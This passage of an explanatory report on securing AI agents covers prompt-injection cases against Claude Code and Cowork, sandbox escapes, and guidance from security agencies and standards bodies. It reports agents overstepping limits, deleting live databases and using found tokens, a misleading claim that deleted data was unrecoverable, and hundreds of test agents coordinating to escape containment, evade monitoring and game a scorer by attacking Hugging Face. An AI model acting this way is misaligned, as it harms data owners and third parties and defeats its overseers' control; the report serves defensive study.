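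The same problem can affect any safeguard that depends on consent. Developers tend to treat files on their own computer as safe, though a stranger may have written them. Visual Studio Code opens an untrusted project in a restricted mode with agents disabled, but when the user trusts the project, they also approve the outside tools listed in its settings.

### An employee who passed on an attack

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff with an email disguised as a normal request from a colleague. The email contained a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the user's cloud login details to an outside address. One employee ran it. In 25 repeat runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the details 24 times.

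The 24 out of 25 result shows how reliably this one prompt worked, not how often such tricks work in general. But the reason it worked applies widely. Anthropic's safeguards in and around the model compare the agent's actions with what the user asked for, and here the user had asked for the theft. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found something similar in auto mode, where the approver allowed every action researchers tried when they put an instruction in the user's own message.

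CaMeL would not have helped either, because its guarantee assumes that the request itself can be trusted. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this case, namely a network rule that blocks the transfer and a file rule that keeps the login details out of reach. It has since designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, whatever the user says. This is a useful extra layer, but it works only if the classifier recognises the transfer.

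After the exercise, staff discussed the prompt on Slack, the company's messaging service, until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read it. The researchers added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Data that left through an approved address

Cowork's network rules let the virtual machine contact Anthropic's servers, because the product can't work without them. Outside researchers showed that a hostile file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to the attacker's account on those servers. Every part of the sandbox worked as intended, and the proxy let the files through because the address was on its list of allowed addresses.

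Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that in January the security company PromptArmor found the weakness in Cowork, which had already been found in Claude Code the previous October. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier report but hadn't fixed the problem.

Anthropic used to think of its list of approved addresses as a set of safe destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. Anthropic's own servers answer questions, but they also store files for anyone with an account. Checking who owned the address would not have helped here, because it still belonged to its rightful owner, unlike the approved address in the Agentforce case, which had passed to someone else.

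The office has the same problem. If its virtual machine may contact only the bank and the mail server, an agent that follows the instructions in the hostile invoice can still email the supplier list to the thief. The office needs to restrict what the agent can do at each address, for example by allowing mail only to staff and registered suppliers, and payments only from one account.

Anthropic's fix follows this reasoning. A new proxy inside the virtual machine accepts only requests with the token issued for that session, so an upload to someone else's account fails. The proxy has to do this check because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from any other customer's. Parker describes a related plan for Chrome, with one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version has only the list of sites where the agent may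 also click and type.

OpenAI (2026) also restricts where Codex can connect when OpenAI staff use it. Codex can connect to expected destinations, is blocked from certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample settings allow every address under openai.com, so the same question arises about what an agent could do there. OpenAI reduces the risk by tying Codex logins to the company's own workspace.

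Anthropic also notes that the failure was in a proxy its own engineers had written, while the widely used isolation software in its products held. Attackers had been exposing flaws in that software for years before anyone used it for AI agents. A company building its own agent should therefore probably write as little of the isolation boundary itself as it can.

### Isolation that kept the defenders out

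Large companies install security software on employees' computers to detect and stop suspicious programs. When such companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent. The virtual machine that confined the agent also hid its activity from the security software, which could detect only that a virtual machine was running.

Anthropic lets administrators collect a record of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. The delay matters most for leaks.

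Security software can observe more of what Codex does. At OpenAI, that software raises an alert when Codex does something unusual, and an AI system then examines Codex's logs. These record what the user asked for, which actions the approver allowed and which connections the network rules blocked. The security team uses the analysis to distinguish an attack from a mistake. Microsoft runs each agent in a separate session with its own account, so the records show whether a person or an agent made a change.

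A small office with no security team loses little by using a sealed virtual machine, but a bank that must monitor every computer may prefer weaker isolation that lets its staff see what is running inside.

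## What incident investigations show

Logs of an agent's activity are most useful after an accident, when investigators work out which safeguards failed and in what order. The best-documented accidents range from the deletion of a single database to an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

### Accidents with deployed agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent could run commands on the live database, so only the instruction protected the data. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the database, but Lemkin did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate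 development databases from live ones.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a worse accident in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent in the Cursor editor ran into a login problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete data. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

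Both accounts come mainly from the customers, so they are better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. The outcomes differed because Lemkin's earlier version survived the deletion, while a single command destroyed both PocketOS's database and its backups. A backup limits damage only if the agent has no access to it, and it cannot help with a leak like the one from Anthropic's Cowork.

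### What OpenAI's isolation was for

A much fuller record exists for an incident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report reconstructs the events, often to the minute.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs it without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because they would hide what the model can do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, ran with reduced safeguards and accounted for less of the activity. Because many of the usual restraints were missing, safety depended mostly on the environment the models ran in.

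Each agent worked in its own container, without direct internet access. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal service that fetched packages for them. OpenAI wanted this arrangement to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations, show staff what each model did on the network, and keep agents with different tasks separate.

The models got out through this shared service, which they were allowed to use.

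### Almost eight weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the shared service. Around this time, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and getting forbidden internet access. | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
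| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. | Nobody noticed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Nobody noticed. |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised an alert about attacks on OpenAI's own systems. | Staff began to stop the tests. |

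Each early warning had a plausible innocent explanation. A test of hacking skills produces traffic that looks like hacking, so the on-call staff had some reason to treat the June alert as normal. But they had already learned that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, which was not part of the test.

The repair in July removed the known flaw, but agents found a different one less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

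Agents started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Once inside Hugging Face, they ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative control over several groups of machines.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the intrusion, and the alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's systems. While investigating that attack, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they discovered OpenAI's part in the intrusion.

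The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents started reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

### How the layers failed together

The shared service caused two boundaries to fail, because agents used it both to reach the internet and to communicate with each other. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet, but network controls blocked it at first. The agent then went through the shared service instead.

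Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their attempts were far from independent, because a single agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. The number of agents affected could therefore grow much faster than the number of discoveries.

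The models' training was also a weak safeguard. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined in.

OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

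(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for solving tasks by forbidden methods, and that agents tried these methods more often as training went on.

An experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports the link with training. Researchers trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

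OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already used software to read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The software covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests, where OpenAI needed it most.

The two investigations differ on motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A network rule should work whatever the motive, but developers need to know the motive to train the behaviour away.

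Outsiders have checked only part of what happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7–13 July and did not examine the planned remedies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at that week. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside report, but Wijk and colleagues say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions.

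### The remedies

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and soon removed the package service from that research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused some training of models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

The longer-term changes address several of the layers that failed:

- High-risk code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, which separates it from the host computer more strongly than a container does.
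- Two independent layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding group of machines. Agents and compromised services should be unable to change either.
- New tools will let staff find and stop every test of a given type at once.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

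Under the last rule, when nobody is sure, staff would need a reason to let a run continue. In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the runs would have paused by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets.

That assumes the alert would have counted as severe and that staff would have obeyed the rule. People who click through permission prompts may also get used to dismissing alerts, particularly if each pause holds up expensive research. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, but this wouldn't stop staff who are present from dismissing an alert too quickly.

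The virtual machines need the other layers around them. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites a test published by the security company Trail of Bits, in which the cybersecurity model GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly defeated an ordinary virtual machine. The tester attributed this to the machine having too many features, each of which may contain a flaw. Even a simulated display adds some risk. A virtual machine with fewer features should do better, for the same reason that Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to test completely.

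One of the new rules bars high-risk agents from direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific work. This exception leaves a gap, because agents used a service of this kind in May to write to an outside website. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such services, and the protection now depends heavily on how well it does so.

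Agents have also continued to escape containment. According to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after an agent contacted an outside chatbot. This time the company caught the agent, apparently before it did any serious damage.

### Two estimates made afterwards

OpenAI offers two reasons to think its products are safer than the test setup. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. This tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

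Both estimates are retrospective. OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so it is unsurprising that the monitor detects it. A different kind of attack would be a fairer test. Staff would also have had to act on an alert, and they let the run continue after receiving one on 27 June.

The 100-fold reduction comes from what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments. If it applied equally to all 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part. The real number might have been lower, because many agents joined only after finding messages from others. Perhaps none would have taken part, or only one very capable agent.

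More importantly, the estimate describes conditions that ExploitGym deliberately leaves out. OpenAI wants to know what a model can do without restraints, so it cannot rely on all of them to keep the test safe. It could keep some, such as a monitor that leaves legitimate attempts alone but ends the run if an agent leaves the test environment.

### Test environments with an open connection

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April, about three months before the review.

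These models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment, which Irregular ran. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What happened | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
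| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model stopped, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

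The false statement in the prompt contributed to the damage by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's models behaved better with an accurate description of the sandbox. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

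Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. In April it had started a company-wide effort to harden its systems, which included blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A classifier now monitors Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests, blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

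Before each evaluation, outside testers must check that the sandbox is sealed and that the tasks are solvable. Anthropic recommends that they first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

OpenAI (2026) reports a similar accident at Irregular, in which one of its models attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target's. The two competing AI developers had the same weakness because they used the same outside company.

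In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which systems they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by a model from another company. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. This suggests that monitoring can make online tests less dangerous, though an agent can do a lot in three days.

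In October 2026 Anthropic chose the simpler solution of cutting live web access for internal evaluations. Southern (2026) reports this change in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, along with the finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Without a connection, a test cannot affect a real website, whatever the model infers about its surroundings. The tests presumably become less realistic, since a saved copy of a website doesn't respond as the original would. The change also doesn't cover ordinary internal use, where some of the behaviour occurred.

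### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

An incident proves that a failure is possible, and a good investigation can show how several layers failed together, but neither shows how often such failures happen. For example, Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs give a rate of about one in 47,000. A later and much wider search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, found four incidents (including the original three), or about one in 120 million transcripts.

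The incident rate was 2,500 times lower in the second search because that search included far more activity in which an incident of this kind was unlikely, not because the models had become that much safer. All four incidents happened in environments built by the same partner, so the faulty connection probably mattered more than the total number of runs. To calculate a useful rate, Anthropic would have to count only runs in which the connection was open and the model had some reason to use it.

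An experiment can control those conditions. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's escape rates have a clear denominator, but using them to forecast escapes in an office requires knowing how often the agent there will encounter a similar incentive and flaw.

Incident counts also depend on whether companies look for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases because OpenAI had disclosed one, and two of the victims had not noticed anything. A company that never searches its logs could therefore report no incidents even if some had occurred.

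METR has documented dozens more cases across the major companies. It wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, The Decoder reports. A common log would at least allow comparisons from year to year, provided the companies search equally hard for incidents.

METR's next investigation will be less restricted than the one at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks.

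### Whether sandboxing is enough

The incidents have started an argument about how much protection a sandbox can offer. In a September essay quoted by Willison (2026), Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but still changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared service.

Personal and office agents share services too, such as email, chat and documents. Green argues that this creates the conditions for a worm, an attack that copies itself from one system to the next. A hostile message would take over one agent, which would then send the message to others. Researchers at OpenAI have shown that models will pass on such messages, though Green knows of no case outside an experiment.

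Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, instead sees the main problem as an inability to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. This view has some merit. OpenAI's sandbox depended on a service with its own internet access, while the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft sit on a network without outside connections and so would not have offered that route. A reliable way to compare sandboxes would help a company that has to buy one.

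OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. A rating based on known flaws would have missed them. The rating would need to include how much remains protected when one component fails, which is harder to test.

Anthropic puts more weight on the model, arguing that containment and monitoring can catch a dangerous action but don't address why the model took it. This is a good reason to improve training, but training alone would be a poor substitute for isolation, because over 90% of one group of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as wrong.

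The disagreement is smaller for an agent that needs no outside connection, because how well a sealed sandbox contains it depends mostly on the sandbox's software. Most useful agents need some connection. The office agent, for example, has to read and answer mail from strangers, so a worm could spread through its mailbox even though the sandbox protects the computer.

Limits on the agent's actions can still slow a worm down. The average number of further agents that each hijacked agent takes over is roughly

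messages per hour × hours until someone stops it × share of messages that succeed

A worm dies out if each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose one message in 1,000 succeeds and the office takes three hours to notice. An agent that can send 1,000 messages an hour would infect three others on average, and the worm would spread. With a limit of ten messages an hour, the average falls to 0.03.

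A better-written message that succeeds 5% of the time would raise it to 1.5 despite the limit, and the office would then have to stop its agent in less than two hours.

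## What security agencies and standards bodies advise

Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, and five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. Its recommended measures include rate limits, which could slow such a worm. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. They also suggest asking whether a job needs an agent at all, because dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

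The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario:

- Privilege: a purchasing agent has far more access than it needs, and an attacker takes advantage of it.
- Design and configuration: a customer support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, after an attacker has taken over one of its components.
- Behaviour: an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs.
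- Structure: a group of agents keeps handing unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, and some agents then accept others' invented results as true.
- Accountability: several agents handle a payment that goes wrong, and nobody can work out which of them caused the error.

All five scenarios are hypothetical. The agencies cite no incident data or measurements of how well their recommendations work. They may know of attacks they can't publish, but readers can't check this. They acknowledge that current tests are weak, and think this makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. That is a reason for caution, but it also means that nobody has reliably tested many of the recommended measures on agents.

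The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices and doesn't rank them by effect or cost. A government department can assign a team to work through them, but a small office needs to know which few to adopt first.

### The purchasing agent

The first scenario closely resembles the office with the invoice agent. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs show only normal activity by a trusted agent.

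The six agencies group their measures by the stage at which an organisation would apply them. Several would have helped here.

| Stage | Some recommended measures | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A separate identity and minimal permissions for each agent | The attacker could not edit contracts if the agent could only read them |
| Development | A list of approved tool versions, checked regularly; separate agents for reading and acting | The organisation might notice the altered tool, or the tool might have no route to payments |
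| Deployment | Little access at first, extended in steps; isolation of high-risk agents | Fewer systems would be exposed, and each extension would prompt a review |
| Operation | Credentials issued for one privileged action; human approval of high-impact actions | The attacker would have less time to act, and a person could refuse a payment |

Minimal permissions would have done the most to protect the contracts. An agent that approves purchases needs to read contracts but not edit them, so removing its write access would have kept them safe whichever tool the attacker took over.

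The payments are harder to protect, because approving them is the agent's job. Stronger identity checks would not have stopped the attacker, who was using the real agent and its real credentials. The agencies point out that this is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. Human approval might have stopped the payments, but fewer than one in seven of the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command. The agencies don't discuss how attention declines with repeated approvals. A payment cap enforced by the bank would fit their advice to set hard constraints and would not depend on the approver's attention.

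The agencies also suggest using redundant agents to check each other's outputs, and a second agent to check new tasks against policy. These checks would add less protection than they appear to if all the agents run on the same model, because they may fail together.

### New advice after the summer's incidents

More recent American advice draws more on real incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from test environments. (An executive order in September made "super intelligence" the US government's official term for AI.) The document's ten practices are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

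Several of the three agencies' recommendations address problems that occurred at OpenAI. The agencies advise using each piece of test infrastructure only once and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a shared service. The agencies also want companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" flaws in their surroundings, and to verify containment before resuming a test. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

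The document defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's restrictions. This definition excludes prompt injection, so the advice applies more directly to OpenAI's escaped agents than to the hostile invoice. A strict list of permitted network destinations would help in both cases.

The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Companies will find this advice hard to follow. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors in their tests, because there was too much data for people to review. Fixed network rules avoid part of the problem, since they work whether or not anyone reads the logs.

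### Standards and industry advice

NIST is preparing its own SP 800-53 control overlays for particular uses of AI, similar in form to the SL5 Standard. The volume on agents is planned last. In January 2026 NIST expected to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June and to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. By early December, the project page still listed only a 2025 concept paper and the January outline. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

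NIST builds each overlay by matching known attacks to existing controls. If an attack is missing from its list, the overlay may also lack the defence against it. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft update of the list, focused on agents and based on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research. Comments are open until 18 December. NIST has also begun a series of posts on how to identify agents and control their access, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

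The European standards body ETSI is further ahead. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles that run from design to disposal. It covers AI systems in general, but several provisions suit agents well. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of each. If developers can't fix a threat, they must tell the operator, who must tell the users. ETSI acknowledges that some extra risk will remain after all the controls are in place.

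ETSI requires operators to have a tested recovery plan ("shall") but only recommends that they be able to restore "a known good state" ("should"). PocketOS, which lost its database and the backups stored with it, would have needed the ability to restore its data more than a recovery plan.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this doesn't make it law. Companies can use some European standards to show that they comply with a particular EU law, but *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, doesn't link this one to any directive or regulation.

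The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a preliminary overview based on discussions with security experts. The overview divides an agent into the model, the system around it, the "harness" (the software that runs the agent's loop) and the tools. The Forum expects failures in the model and the harness to be hard to predict, and recommends fixed limits on tools and the environment to contain the damage. Its account of CaMeL is too favourable because it describes the guarantee without the assumptions behind it. However, it is franker about approval fatigue than the six agencies are, and warns that some forms of human approval may create only an illusion of oversight.

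All these documents favour least privilege, several layers of protection and human oversight. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the writers borrow from one another. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the ETSI standard to earlier British and American guidance. ETSI also cites publications by NIST, the Australian Signals Directorate, Google and OpenAI, and the six agencies recommend the ETSI standard as further reading. A mistaken recommendation could therefore spread through all of them. Theory and incidents also support least privilege, but the data from Claude Code suggest that routine human approval deserves less confidence.

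### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains binding security duties, but they apply to few users of agents. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, and to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Developers may use backups or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require any particular safeguard. It also doesn't specify how to measure robustness, and asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

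EU lawmakers have postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 55 covers companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the risks of the most capable models. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal problems and shortcomings in both articles.

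The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the details of Article 55. Under its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), as ASIS International summarises it, companies must protect their models and buildings against theft and unauthorised access, including by insiders. The code is voluntary, and the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

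These rules would help to protect the weights behind the office agent, but neither article would require the office to cap the agent's payments.

| Document | Binding? | Status in early December 2026 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the six agencies | No | Published in May 2026 | Expert judgement, hypothetical scenarios |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | No | First version, October 2026 | Recent incidents, established security practice |
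| Overlays from NIST | No | In preparation, with agents last | Research literature, expert advice |
| Standard from ETSI | No | Adopted in December 2025 | Earlier guidance |
| Brief from Frontier Model Forum | No | Preliminary overview | Discussions among security experts |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 | Legislation |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for the most capable models | In application since August 2025 | Legislation |
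| EU code of practice | No, but companies can use it to show compliance | Published in July 2025 | Expert working groups |

### Why companies give agents more access

The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is far from current practice at Anthropic, whose engineers routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service.

The six agencies have good reasons to be cautious. Agents can act faster than people can monitor them, may behave differently when tested, and can combine tools in ways nobody foresaw. Much of the agencies' audience runs critical infrastructure, where a failure could harm the public. The incidents later that year showed that even leading AI companies could lose control of their agents.

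Companies reply that an agent without access can't do much useful work. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day. Granting permissions for each update and withdrawing them afterwards would be safer, but would defeat much of the purpose of automating the job. The Forum also thinks that skilled users who accept more risk may reasonably use agents for more sensitive work. Anthropic adds that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely.

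The two positions partly concern different organisations. Anthropic has engineers who can restart an internal service, and its customers may never notice the interruption. A hospital or a power company can tolerate less disruption. But access that can take down a service may also expose secrets, and restarting the service doesn't make them secret again.

Whether a task is low-risk also depends on the limits around it. Suppose the office agent saves the bookkeeper two hours a day. At $30 an hour and 250 working days, that is worth $15,000 a year. If one serious failure could empty the $200,000 account, the agent is worth using only if such a failure has less than a 7.5% chance of happening each year:

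$15,000 ÷ $200,000 = 7.5%

Under the limits of $200 a payment and ten payments an hour, the bookkeeper has to spend an hour a day on larger invoices, which halves the annual saving to $7,500. But a failure caught within three hours now costs at most $6,000, so the office could afford an average of 1.25 failures a year, about 17 times as many as without the limits.

The calculation leaves out the supplier list, which no payment limit protects. It still suggests that the agencies' rule is too blunt if it classifies tasks by subject alone. Their more detailed advice is better because it has organisations classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. Starting with low-risk tasks is sensible for an organisation that hasn't yet classified its actions this way.

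### How many organisations apply the controls

Researchers and official bodies don't appear to have published a survey of how many organisations apply least privilege, sandboxes or spending limits to the agents they use. The closest work covers the companies that build the models. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in a draft of the code with leading AI companies' existing commitments and practices. A published commitment doesn't show how consistently a company keeps it, as OpenAI's gaps in monitoring illustrate.

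Product data are narrow in scope. Anthropic's figures on how many Claude Code users approve commands in advance, for example, cover one product used mostly by software developers, so they can't be used to estimate how common advance approval is in offices or hospitals.

A questionnaire might also make an organisation's practices look better than they are. The organisation in the purchasing scenario could truthfully have answered that it reviewed its agent's permissions, because it had done so once, before the agent started work. Researchers would have to ask when the last review took place and, ideally, inspect the settings.
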